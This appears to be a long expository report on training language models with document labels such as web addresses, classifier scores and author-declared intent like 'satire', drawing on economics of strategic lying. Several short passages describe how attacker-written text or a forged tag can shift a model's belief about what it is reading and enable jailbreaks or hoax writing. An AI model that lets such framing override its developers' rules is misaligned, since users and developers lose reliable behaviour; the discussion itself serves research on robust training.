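# Author-declared intent labels and inferred metadata in language model training

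## What document labels are and how models are trained on them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a huge collection of web pages, books and code, mostly as bare text that doesn't record where each document came from or what its author intended. A document label is information that the developers supply alongside the text, such as a web address, a date, a toxicity score, or an author's statement that the piece is satire. In what researchers call conditional training, a model trains on labelled documents and can learn which kind of writing goes with which label. A user can later supply a label to get that kind of writing.

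Nearly all of the experiments this report covers use labels that a web crawler recorded or that another program assigned after reading the text. Authors know things about their own documents that these programs can't detect, so it seems plausible that labels from authors would make models easier to steer and more faithful to the values their developers intend, but authors can also lie. No published experiment appears to train the same model on both kinds of label for the same documents, so whether author labels work better has to be judged from indirect evidence.

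In March 2012, the satirical website Free Wood Post ran a story in which Mitt Romney, then running for US president, made an absurd remark about his ancestors and slavery. Brickley (2012), writing to a mailing list on web standards, described how a friend who should have known better searched for the story, found that it looked real enough, and shared it. The site's owners admitted on a separate disclaimer page that the story was false, but in the code of the article's own page they marked it as a plain "Article".

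### Why a model has to guess

A model that trains on the text of that story is worse off than Brickley's friend, because it cannot go and look for the disclaimer. Pretraining, the first stage of training and much the largest, works like this. The model reads the beginning of a document and gives a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training program checks which token really came next and adjusts the model so that this token would have got a higher probability. Then it moves on by one token and does the same again, trillions of times over. The quantity it tries to reduce is the loss:

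loss = − Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

What comes next in a text depends heavily on who is writing and why, so a model that predicts well has to infer something about the writer, even though the formula doesn't mention one. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 short single-author articles and trained a small network on them without labels for who wrote each one. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier that read the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

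With the Romney story the guess is harder. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that its opening sentences look 80% like ordinary news and 20% like satire, and that the next word is the one that makes the quotation absurd. A satirist would write that word there half the time, a reporter one time in a hundred. The best available prediction is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 11%. A model that had the information "satire" from the start could have said 50%. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write out the general rule for a corpus that mixes Wikipedia with Reddit:

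p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

where the sum runs over the possible sources. They draw an awkward consequence from the last factor. It depends only on the text so far, so whoever writes that text controls it, and a few Reddit-like sentences can tip the model into writing like Reddit. A label takes the factor out of the prediction.

Today's models can often tell who wrote an unlabeled text, but this does not show that labels are unnecessary, because knowing who wrote a text is different from knowing what they meant by it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and the model named the reviewer of 55% of them. This skill depends on having read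 the person's writing before. A related model, Opus 5.5, could not identify the author of any of 91 stories by unknown writers.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether models can infer a writer's purpose. Kwon gave models messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. A classifier that read the internal states of two models fresh from pretraining could tell the two wishes apart 99% of the time. But a model can have this information without using it; the chat version of one small model gave unrequested feedback in about a third of the cases where the sender only wanted recognition. Kwon's messages also contain the answer, either as a stated wish or as a strong hint (the birdhouse is a present for the sender's mother). A deadpan satirist deliberately leaves out such hints, which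 is why the Romney story fooled a careful reader.

### Three labels for one article

The story's web address is observed metadata, which the crawler recorded when it collected the page, without anyone stating or judging what the story was for. It can still be very informative, because a model trained with web addresses can learn that almost everything on a particular site is a joke. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text with geographic labels, suggests that the address likely carries most of the signal in such metadata, partly because it identifies the outlet, and that developers lose this signal when they reduce a corpus to plain text. The address can't distinguish satire from straight reporting on a site that publishes both.

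When an author labels a text "satire", that is a declared label, specifically an intent label, because it describes what the text is meant to do. Brickley wondered in his message whether web publishers might get a special type for such pages. The web vocabulary schema.org now has one, *SatiricalArticle*, for articles "unlikely to be literally true", though its status is still "pending". Most authors have no such label. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), a critical essay on training corpora, counts opting out of training among the few ways they can state their intent, but opting out doesn't show whether a text is a joke.

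Now suppose a classifier gives the story an inferred label of "misinformation, 0.7". *WISE* (2025), a comparison of small classifiers on this task, notes that programs built to separate satire from real news often pick up fake news as well, because satire and fake news share so much language. *FakeSpotter* (2026) presents a misinformation detector and acknowledges the same weakness, since satire has the emotional loading, villains and unfalsifiable claims of misinformation but the opposite intent. The paper calls this a structural limit on any classifier without access to the author's intent. The 0.7 score may therefore be a reasonable reading of the text but is wrong about what the author meant.

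### The training line

To train on a label, developers write it into the document as a tag, usually a line at the top. For the Romney story the possibilities look like this:

```
URL: freewoodpost.com

[text of the story]
```

```
Author's intent: satire

[text of the story]
```

```
Classifier: misinformation, 0.7

[text of the story]
```

The address line copies the template that Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used for their method MeCo; the other two only change what the line contains. From there training goes on as before, with a small change to the loss:

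loss = − Σ log p(document token | tag, document tokens before it)

The training loss is summed over the story's tokens but not the tag's, a technique called loss masking. The model can still use the tag as context, but it isn't trained to predict it. Gao and colleagues adopted loss masking because training on the tag's tokens slightly hurt performance in their early runs.

Developers differ on whether to include labels in the loss, which trains the model to predict them. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) marks each sentence or line of code as good or bad and includes the marks in the loss. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the technique is no longer limited to small experiments. Every training example began with a line of metadata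 such as content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model had to predict this line too. The developers then masked it, removing it from the loss, on the hypothesis that the model had by then learned to use it. The choice matters for intent labels because a model that never has to predict a label gets no direct practice in deciding which texts deserve it.

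After training, the user picks the tag. Someone who types "Author's intent: satire" and then "Mitt Romney told reporters" should get a joke, while "Author's intent: report" before the same words should produce news. The tag is now a request, whereas in training it was a claim, possibly false, about a document that already existed.

### Control codes

Generating text to fit a stated attribute is an older idea, but Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) brought it to large language models with *CTRL*. Their model had 1.63 billion parameters, making it the largest publicly released at the time. They trained it on 140 gigabytes of text and put a "control code" in front of every sequence.

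The codes came from where the text came from. Text from Wikipedia got the code "Wikipedia", and text from the Reddit forums r/jokes and r/nosleep got "Joke" and "Horror". General web pages got "Links" and their own address. With the prompt "A knife", the code "Horror" produced a stabbing, while "Reviews" produced "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." Users could even make up addresses. Given an invented CNN link about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair when the date in the link was September 2007, and about Obama and Cameron when it was 2014. (Blair had left office that June, so the code steered the model to the right era without making it accurate.)

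The "Joke" label is observed metadata, not a declared label. Posting in r/jokes comes close to declaring a purpose, but Keskar and colleagues recorded the forum without asking the author, and plenty of posts in any forum don't fit its name. The star rating on Amazon reviews, which CTRL could take as an extra code from 1.0 to 5.0, is a better candidate for a declared label because the reviewer sets it. But the rating can mostly be inferred from the text. Andreas recounts an experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the ratings, and a single unit inside it could tell positive reviews from negative ones with 92% accuracy. Star ratings are therefore a poor test of declared labels, which are most useful when the text alone doesn't make clear what they declare.

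Although CTRL was trained on observed metadata, it can also infer labels for a text by finding which control codes make that text most probable. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three were r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Without the full stop, r/conspiracy dropped out of the top three and a forum for simple explanations took first place. Keskar and colleagues warn against treating these attributions as a measure of truth, and the effect of the full stop suggests that they may not be very stable.

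### Throwing the article away instead

Many developers filter out doubtful documents, which also requires a label. In the version Korbak and colleagues define, a program scores each document, and documents with an average score below some threshold contribute nothing to the loss. If the developers discard everything that scores above 0.5 for misinformation, they lose the Romney story, and the model never learns from it how satire sounds. Conditional training keeps the story in the corpus under its tag.

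The case for filtering is that a model can hardly imitate text it has never read. Korbak and colleagues instead want the model to learn from bad text without producing it. They argue that good text is already scarce, that earlier work found severe losses of capability from removing everything undesirable, and that less varied training data can make a model less robust. Their argument seems right, but it depends on accurate labels. Tagging the Romney story as misinformation keeps it in the training data but groups it with hoaxes, so the model may learn that jokes and lies are the same sort of thing. Developers can also combine filtering with labeling. The team behind *Step 3.5 Flash* sorted web pages into five quality tiers, discarded the bottom two, and added metadata lines to the rest.

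### What a label might improve

Researchers who report that labels work are often measuring different things. One is learning speed, meaning whether the model reaches the same general ability after training on less text. Another is steerability, meaning how strongly and reliably the tag "satire" makes the output satirical. The third is value adherence. If the developers want an honest model, it should tell a user who types no tag that Romney never made the remark, and it should keep doing so under pressure and after further training.

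Training on labels can make a model easier to steer without improving its predictions on unlabelled text or its values. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages and found that labels improved average prediction only when the model also got the label at test time. A gain in steering may not appear when the user omits the tag. Steerability can even work against values, since a stranger can type the tag "hoax" and a model that responds perfectly to tags will write one. Castillo and colleagues therefore test how strongly their model responds to steering separately from how well it withstands hostile prompts.

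Value adherence is the hardest of the three to establish, because it has to last. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a chat assistant's character as a patchwork of the many speakers in its training text, inheriting whatever values those pieces contain. That account gives developers a reason to care about labels during pretraining. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used documents to teach a model concern for animals. A test right after this training would have shown success, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

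The central question is whether labels that authors declare improve any of these things more than observed or inferred labels do, and how much of the gain remains when some authors lie. The main pretraining studies do not answer it, because CTRL and MeCo mainly used web addresses and other marks of origin, while Korbak and colleagues and Castillo and colleagues used labels that programs computed from the text. Their results may not apply to declared intent, which could work better or worse. The author of the Romney story could supply the one fact that the text conceals, but the author of a real hoax could also type "satire", whereas an address recorded by a crawler doesn't depend on the author's honesty.

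## What theory says about honest and dishonest labels

The damage a false label does depends on how heavily the model relies on labels, which probability theory helps explain. Economics helps explain how many labels will be false, since that depends on what authors gain by lying. Most of the economics concerns job applicants, borrowers and websites, so applying it to training data takes some extrapolation.

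### The mixture equation

Write c for the text so far, x for the next token and f for the kind of document, say satire or news. The probability that the document is of kind f and continues with x is

p(x, f | c) = p(x | c, f) × p(f | c)

If every document is of exactly one kind, adding this up over all the kinds leaves the probability of x alone:

p(x | c) = Σ p(x | c, f) × p(f | c)

This is the rule that Castillo and colleagues apply to Wikipedia and Reddit. The factor p(f | c) is the model's belief about what it is reading, and it follows Bayes' rule, which is easiest to read as odds:

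odds of satire after reading c = odds before × p(c | satire) / p(c | news)

Suppose the odds of satire to news start at 1 to 4, and an attacker writes three sentences that are each five times as likely to appear in satire as in news. If each sentence counts as independent evidence, the odds rise to 125 to 4, and the model gives satire a 97% probability. Whoever writes the text can control that probability in this way. Castillo and colleagues blame this for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its developers' rules) and for accidental drift from a model's intended behaviour.

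A label removes p(f | c) from the prediction provided that it is true and the attacker cannot write it. A tag at the top of a document is text, so anyone who controls that part of the prompt can type any tag. Castillo and colleagues therefore pass their labels through a separate part of the network, which the text cannot alter. This prevents the person typing the prompt from changing a label, but it would not prevent an author from lying before training began.

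Labels also have a drawback, because a model that receives f as an input gets less practice at inferring it. Higuchi and colleagues could measure this because their artificial languages came from 32 known grammars, and the metadata identified the grammar behind each sequence. Half of the training sequences carried metadata and half had blanks. Given the first five tokens of a sequence and no metadata, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while a model trained with full metadata never did so. Given 25 tokens, the two models scored 82% and 83%. If real text behaves the same way, models trained with labels will do worse for users who type a short question and no tag.

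### What a label adds to the text

Information theory puts a number on what a label is worth. Let C be the text so far, Y the text still to come and F the label. H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for a perfect predictor who has read C, measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). The value of the label is the uncertainty it removes:

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

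With the same invented numbers for the Romney story, a label reduces the uncertainty about whether the absurd word comes next from 0.49 bits to 0.26 bits, a difference of 0.23 bits.

Castillo and colleagues prove that a model that ignores the label cannot get its average loss below H(Y | C), while a model that uses it can reach H(Y | C, F). The wider this gap, the more a model can lower its training loss by learning to use the label. They deliberately widen the gap by splicing pieces of text together so that the earlier text predicts what follows less well.

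The same quantity has another form, which is more revealing here:

I(Y; F | C) = H(F | C) − H(F | C, Y)

For an inferred label the last term is zero, because a program computed the label from the text and so the complete text determines it. The label's value is then H(F | C), the reader's remaining uncertainty about the label. This falls to zero once the reader can determine the label from the text, so someone who has the complete document learns nothing new from the label. The value is also zero when the model has to supply the label itself. Castillo and colleagues show that a label predicted from the context alone adds no information about what comes next, so their method does not lower the loss when the model writes unaided, though it does let the user steer the model.

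All this assumes a perfect reader. A classifier trained on human judgements may recognise irony that a small language model would miss, and its labels can teach the model some of that skill. But this is knowledge about texts in general, and the classifier still has no information about the particular author beyond the text itself.

With a declared label, the last term can be positive because the author may know things that even the complete text doesn't reveal. That knowledge is the reason to ask authors, but the term is subtracted, so within a single document, training uses only the part of a declaration that is reflected in the text. If satires and hoaxes matched word for word, for example, the tags "satire" and "hoax" would predict the same text, and the model would learn to write the same thing under both.

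This looks bad for declared labels, but I think it is less bad than it looks.

In most real cases, satire and hoaxes differ on average, but many individual pieces could be either. A classifier has to guess on those pieces and will label some satire as hoaxes, so a model trained on its labels learns a less distinct version of each. Honest declarations label these pieces correctly, so the model can learn differences that aren't obvious in any single document.

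A label can also help the model predict other documents. If a model stores Romney's supposed remark as a fact, it will predict later reports about him slightly worse, and a "satire" tag could help it avoid the mistake. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found an effect of this kind. The researchers gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases, along with separate questions and answers about the people. One random string marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and another marked definitions that contradicted them. They then trained the model on new tagged definitions without any accompanying questions and answers. The model absorbed the definitions with the reliable tag more fully, and its answers to questions about the new aliases reflected this.

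Neither tag meant anything beforehand, so the model can only have learned the difference from how well the tagged text predicted text elsewhere. The effect was small, though, and in one test the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result.

### A break-even point for lying

Take a made-up corpus in which 80% of documents are sincere and 20% are manipulative (advertising dressed up as advice, for example). Every sincere author declares "sincere", and so does a share m of the manipulative ones. Among documents with the label, the sincere share is

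P(sincere | label) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2m)

Suppose a classifier passes 85% of the sincere documents and 20% of the manipulative ones. Of the documents it passes, 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.04), or 94.4%, are sincere. The declared label beats this only if m is below 0.20/0.85, or about 23.5%. The 80/20 split cancels out, so this threshold is the same for any mix of sincere and manipulative documents.

| Manipulative authors who declare "sincere" | Labelled documents that are sincere |
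|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 97.6% |
| 23.5% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 88.9% |
| 100% | 80% |

At the break-even point, the declared label still has an advantage because it keeps every sincere document, while the classifier rejects 15% of them. But this generously assumes that every sincere author fills in the label. If only half of them do, the break-even point also halves, to about 12%. Checking whether real misreporting stays below such levels requires records from systems in which people label themselves.

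A developer can also require both labels. The odds that a document is sincere start at 4 to 1. With m at 50%, the declaration doubles the odds, and passing the classifier multiplies them by 0.85/0.20, or 4.25. The odds are then 34 to 1, so 97.1% of the documents with both labels are sincere, a higher share than with either label alone.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the errors are independent, that is, if a manipulative document with a false label is no more likely than any other manipulative document to fool the classifier. An adversary has an incentive to make it more likely. If all the manipulative documents that pass the classifier also carry the false label, the sincere share drops back to 94.4% and the declaration adds nothing. If adversaries rewrite every falsely labeled document until it passes, the share drops to 87.2%, which is worse than using the declaration alone, because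 the classifier then catches none of the falsely labeled documents and still rejects 15% of the sincere ones.

Authors do seem to rewrite in this way. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, model writers who face a penalty if a detector flags their text as machine-written and who can edit it to avoid being flagged. The researchers predict that telltale features will become more common and then less common, and they find this pattern in the word frequencies of scientific abstracts. Honest writers who like a word such as "delve" have a reason to edit too. Authors can therefore manipulate an inferred label as well, although they have to change the text and not just the tag.

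### When lying pays

Whether m is 5% or 50% depends on what authors want. Economists use "cheap talk" for claims that anyone can make freely. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the idea with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability and is applying to a firm with one demanding job and one undemanding job. If she would be miserable in a job that doesn't match her ability, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the firm learns nothing.

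A company that publishes advertising as advice wants to label everything "inform." A novelist probably has less incentive to mislabel her work, since she gains little if a model mistakes her plot for news.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens in between, when the better-informed party wants to exaggerate somewhat. They showed that messages then reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that communication can be more informative when the two parties' interests are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

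Authors can have reason to label a range honestly even when they would exaggerate an exact score. Suppose documents are spread evenly on a scale from 0 (pure persuasion) to 1 (pure information), and every author wants the model to treat the text as 0.1 more informative than it is. If authors report exact scores, they all add 0.1, the model learns to subtract it, they add 0.2, and so on. With only two labels, "mostly persuasion" and "mostly information", a cut-off at 0.3 is stable. The model treats the lower group as 0.15 on average and the upper group as 0.65. An author at 0.3 would like to be treated as 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so either label suits them equally. Authors below the cut-off prefer the lower label because the upper one would exaggerate more than they want.

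If an author wants to exaggerate by b, the cut-off is 0.5 − 2b. When b reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero and the labels carry no information. A few coarse intent labels might therefore stay honest where a self-assigned score would not, at least among authors who want to exaggerate only slightly.

Cheap talk always has another stable outcome, in which the listener ignores whatever the speaker says and the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. The same could happen with labels. If developers ignore them, authors won't fill them in carefully, and developers will then be right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when people share a language and their interests agree. They also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests.

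Lying often takes effort or money, however. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues describe a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" may alter their data before the Jury sees it. The Contestant does so whenever the gain from acceptance outweighs the effort or expense of the change. For example, the number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, but if schools selected on it, parents could buy books that no one reads. When changes are difficult or expensive enough, the Jury can design a classifier that allows for them. Typing a different word into a metadata field takes almost no effort, so the Jury can do little to allow for it.

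Some false labels defeat the author's own purpose. Hardt and colleagues note that a spammer can remove the link to malware from a message, but the message is then useless. A "satire" label that readers can see would similarly spoil a hoax, but one hidden in the page's code would not. In the model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, people inflate their claims even when lying carries a penalty, and those at the top of the scale all send the same message.

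Developers can add a price of their own by checking some labels and punishing the false ones. Lying then pays only if

gain from lying > probability of detection × loss if caught

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) prove a condition of this form in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* and illustrate it with a rejected loan applicant. The applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or inflate a self-reported asset figure at a cost of 0.2, so lying saves 0.4. Getting caught costs 2, including the lost loan and a penalty. The applicant lies when the chance of detection is 5%, because the expected loss is only 0.1, but earns the credential when the chance is 40% and the expected loss is 0.8. The two options are equally good at 20%, where the expected loss equals the 0.4 saved by lying.

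False intent labels are hard to detect. A lender can ask for bank statements, but a developer who doubts a "satire" label often has only the text, and a program that judges the label from the text is just another classifier. Audits are therefore likely to work worst on the labels that add the most information to the text.

If developers catch one lie in a hundred, deterring lies requires that a caught author lose a hundred times what a lie gains. But an author who can start a new website under a new name has little to lose. Harsh penalties also hurt honest authors whom an audit wrongly accuses. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that checking more than is needed to deter lying makes people worse off overall.

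### Labels that matter attract lies

Few authors can have much to gain today from mislabelling a document for a language model, because intent labels hardly exist. More will if such labels start to influence what models learn or repeat. Similarly, in the loan example, if the lender doubles the weight on self-reported assets, an applicant needs only half as much faking to make up a fixed shortfall in the score. The cost of lying falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the gain rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so the lender has to detect 25% of lies instead of 20%.

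Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study where this process ends. Their examples include search engines that read websites' text and metadata. Suppose the data at first justify a weight of 1. Once the decision-maker uses that weight, people manipulate the data, which makes the data less informative and lowers the justified weight. After repeated adjustment it may settle at 0.7, where the weight in use and the justified weight agree. Frankel and Kartik prove that the decision-maker does better by committing to a lower weight, say 0.6. People then manipulate less, and the data improve so much that they would justify 0.75, but the decision-maker has to keep using 0.6.

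Ordinary training has no such restraint. It teaches the model to rely on each label as much as the corpus warrants, so a developer who retrains on fresh data every year moves toward the 0.7. Scrambling some of the tags at random would reduce this reliance, but a developer who did this alone would lose accuracy while competitors' models kept rewarding dishonest labels. Misreporting rates from systems where little depends on the label therefore probably understate how often people would misreport labels that models actually use.

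### How a capable model may treat a label

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that a capable predictor would model how its data came about. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into web pages and then, through scraping and filtering, into training data. A camera pointed at a diamond can show the same picture after a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen displaying it in front of the lens.

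A tag is one more thing in the camera's view. A user who types "Author's intent: satire" tells the model that a document carries this tag, which is different from telling it that the document is satire. Hubinger and colleagues note that metadata is still just an observation and could be "faked or mislabelled". With d for the declared label, the mixture equation becomes

p(x | c, d) = Σ p(x | c, d, f) × p(f | c, d)

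and the belief about f is back. Only a perfectly reliable label removes it.

Hubinger and colleagues report informal evidence from versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution, as most real articles with that title probably would. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction claiming a full solution. Another version often classified newspaper excerpts dated after 2022 as inauthentic, even when it had classified the same text as authentic with an earlier date. But it could call an article inauthentic when dated 2050 and authentic when dated 2100, so this is weak evidence that it reasoned consistently about dates.

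The alias experiment is better evidence that models discount labels according to how accurate they have been. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often each tag matched the truth of its definitions, and the more reliable the match, the more sharply the model distinguished between the two tags. The discount applied to the tag as a whole, so a model would also discount honest authors' use of a label that others widely abuse. A model could in principle do better by combining labels, for example by learning that "satire" is reliable from one web address and worthless from another.

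Hubinger and colleagues recommend that developers commit to using only genuine metadata in training, and make this as obvious to the model as possible. This would rule out scrambling tags to reduce the model's reliance on them, though developers who depend on authors' declarations can't fully keep this commitment anyway. They also suggest inserting metadata at random points in the text, so that developers can later ask the model which metadata it predicts. Developers would need to interpret the answer carefully for declared labels, because if hoaxers usually declare "satire", a model that recognises a hoax should predict the tag "satire".

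An imperfect label still offers some protection. In the made-up corpus, the odds that a document is sincere start at 4 to 1, and the declaration raises them to 4/m to 1. If each of an attacker's sentences is five times as likely to come from a manipulative document as from a sincere one, and the model weighs them perfectly, one such sentence is enough to make manipulation more likely than sincerity when there is no label. With the label, it takes two sentences if half of the manipulative authors lie (m = 0.5) and four if only 1% do (m = 0.01).

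## Pretraining experiments with source addresses

Most of the evidence on labels in pretraining comes from web addresses. Every crawled page already has one, so developers don't have to add it. An attacker can forge or hijack an address, but an ordinary author has no field for entering a false one. Experiments with addresses therefore show roughly what effect a label can have when almost nobody falsifies it. They are less informative about intent, because an address doesn't record why a page was written.

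### MeCo's extra point

Gao and colleagues trained their main 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a heavily filtered web corpus. For the first 90% of training, every document had its site's domain (such as en.wikipedia.org) on a line above the text. The last 10% was a cooldown on fresh documents without addresses, so that the model would also work without them.

Gao and colleagues then ran ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, with five solved examples before each question and no address. MeCo averaged 56.7%, against 55.7% for a standard model trained on the same amount of text without addresses. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched that score with a third less text. Stricter filtering helped less. When they kept only the best 70% of a larger pool, the standard model reached 56.0%, though DCLM had already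 been through the same filter once.

MeCo's average gain of one point is spread unevenly across the ten tests. It scored 5.2 points higher than the standard model on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, but lower on three of the other nine. Without OpenBookQA, the average gain is only about half a point. Some of the 5.2-point gain may be noise, since the standard model's score on that test fell from 50.2 after 48 billion tokens to 46.0 at the end of training.

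Gao and colleagues were able to run each experiment only once. To estimate the noise, they took the standard model at the 90% mark and finished its training three times on different text. The averages were 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7. But the three runs share nine tenths of their training, so this small spread doesn't show how far two models trained separately from the start would differ.

Repeated gains provide better evidence. MeCo also beat standard training at three other model sizes, by 0.2 points at 600 million parameters and by 0.6 at both 3 billion and 8 billion, and on two other corpora, by 1.1 and 0.8 points. If addresses made no difference, all six comparisons would favor MeCo by chance only about once in 64 tries, so the effect is probably real, though small.

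MeCo did not get better at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better) was 13.3, against 13.2 for the standard model and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion tokens. This matches what Higuchi and colleagues found with their artificial languages. Gao and colleagues do not know why the test scores rose anyway.

Without the cooldown, a model that saw addresses throughout training averaged 50.3% on the tests without them, more than five points below the standard model. Leaving addresses off 10% of documents throughout training raised the score to 56.4%, nearly as good as saving the unlabelled documents for the end. A 20% cooldown did as well as a 10% one, and a 30% cooldown did slightly worse. Developers who trained a model on intent labels would also need it to work without them, since most users will never type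 a tag.

### Scrambled addresses

Gao and colleagues also changed what the label contained and left everything else alone.

| Label during training | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Domain | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Ending only | org | 56.2 |
| Domain turned into a random string | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

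The row for random strings is the most informative. The strings remove the site's name but preserve the grouping, because every page from the same site gets the same string. The model can still learn from the text that everything under 7dsjuj3a-olp0 is an encyclopedia, and it learned just as fast as with readable names. The small groups matter too, because the score dropped by a few tenths of a point when Gao and colleagues kept only the most common 2% of addresses, which cover 65% of the text, and marked the rest "unknown".

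Grouping may help because the model discovers which groups are worth learning from. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already found a similar effect with biographies of made-up people. One eighth of their training text described people whose biographies appeared 100 times each. The rest was junk, drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared. The junk cut the useful knowledge a model stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put one special token in front of every useful biography, the loss shrank to a factor of two, and when they also repeated each useful biography 300 times, it vanished.

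That token worked without the model being told its meaning because it reliably distinguished text worth memorising from other text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that domain names could do the same for real web pages, and MeCo's results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Gao and colleagues offer another guess, that labels only help the model organise what it reads, without any judgement about which sources are good.

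The table is mildly discouraging for declared labels. Topics that a program inferred from the text worked as well as addresses that a crawler recorded, so there is no sign that learning speed depends on who supplies the label. Asking authors for labels would at least take less computation. Generating the topics took about 1,500 hours of GPU time, as much as training the model, and Gao and colleagues call the method impractical. But a short list of intents such as "inform", "persuade" and "joke" would sort the web into a few enormous groups, much as "org" does, and "org" produced only half of the gain.

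The experiment with random strings does not test the effect of dishonest labels. Scrambling a label changes its wording but keeps the document in its proper group, whereas a false label, such as "satire" on a hoax, puts the document in the wrong group. The experiment therefore shows that learning speed does not depend on the wording of labels, but leaves open how much accuracy matters.

It also doesn't test steering. All the scores in the table come from questions without a label.

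### Coarse and fine labels

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025) seemed to contradict the result for topics. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Some models got each document's full web address, some got a quality score from a classifier, and some got a topic and a format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", each from a list of 24.

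The addresses sped up learning. With them, a model matched the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The quality scores and topics made no difference on their own, and adding either or both to the address removed its benefit. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's recipe, with the cooldown at the end, and it did no better than standard training. They suggest that the different corpus, model or test software may explain this result.

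In November, in *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) made the labels that had failed finer in two ways, and both changes helped. They kept one decimal place in the classifier's score, which had originally been rounded to 3, 4 or 5, and replaced the fixed lists with topics and formats that a language model wrote freely.

| Label at the top of each document | Possible values | Average on nine tests |
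|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7 |
| Rounded quality score | 3 | 46.6 |
| Quality score with a decimal | 26 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from lists | 576 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free text | unlimited | 47.3 |
| Full address | unlimited | 47.7 |
| Five blank tokens, the same on every document | 1 | 47.1 |

Granularity (how finely a label divides the corpus) explains most of the disagreement. The topic labels that worked in MeCo were free text, while those that failed in May came from a list. "Org" is a coarse version of an address, and it also did worse than the finer versions.

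But granularity alone can't explain which labels help, because a quality score with 26 values helped and a topic label with 576 did not. The difference may be in how much each label adds to the text. A model can often infer a page's topic from the first few lines, so a broad topic label soon becomes redundant, but the model may need to read further to judge quality finely. Nobody has tested this explanation.

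The results of combining labels are also harder to explain. An address and a fine-grained quality score together divide the corpus more finely than either does alone, yet a model given both learned quickly at first and ended up about level with a model given neither. This is a warning for developers who hope to add an author's declaration to the address, because a new label may make the old one less useful even when it contains real information.

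Blank tokens carry no information about the document, yet they produced a gain of 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for addresses. Fan and colleagues found that the model had learned to use the five blank tokens differently depending on the text, relying much less on one of them for high-quality documents. Some of a label's apparent benefit may therefore come from giving the model extra tokens to use. The empty markers that surround the label gave no benefit by themselves, so extra tokens help only if the model can use them.

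These differences are all small. The averages for the labels that beat the standard model come from three runs each, which is better than most of this literature, but the standard model's 46.7 is the same figure as in May and seems to come from one run. The lower training loss with full addresses also exaggerates their value, because the model can copy headline words that often appear in the address.

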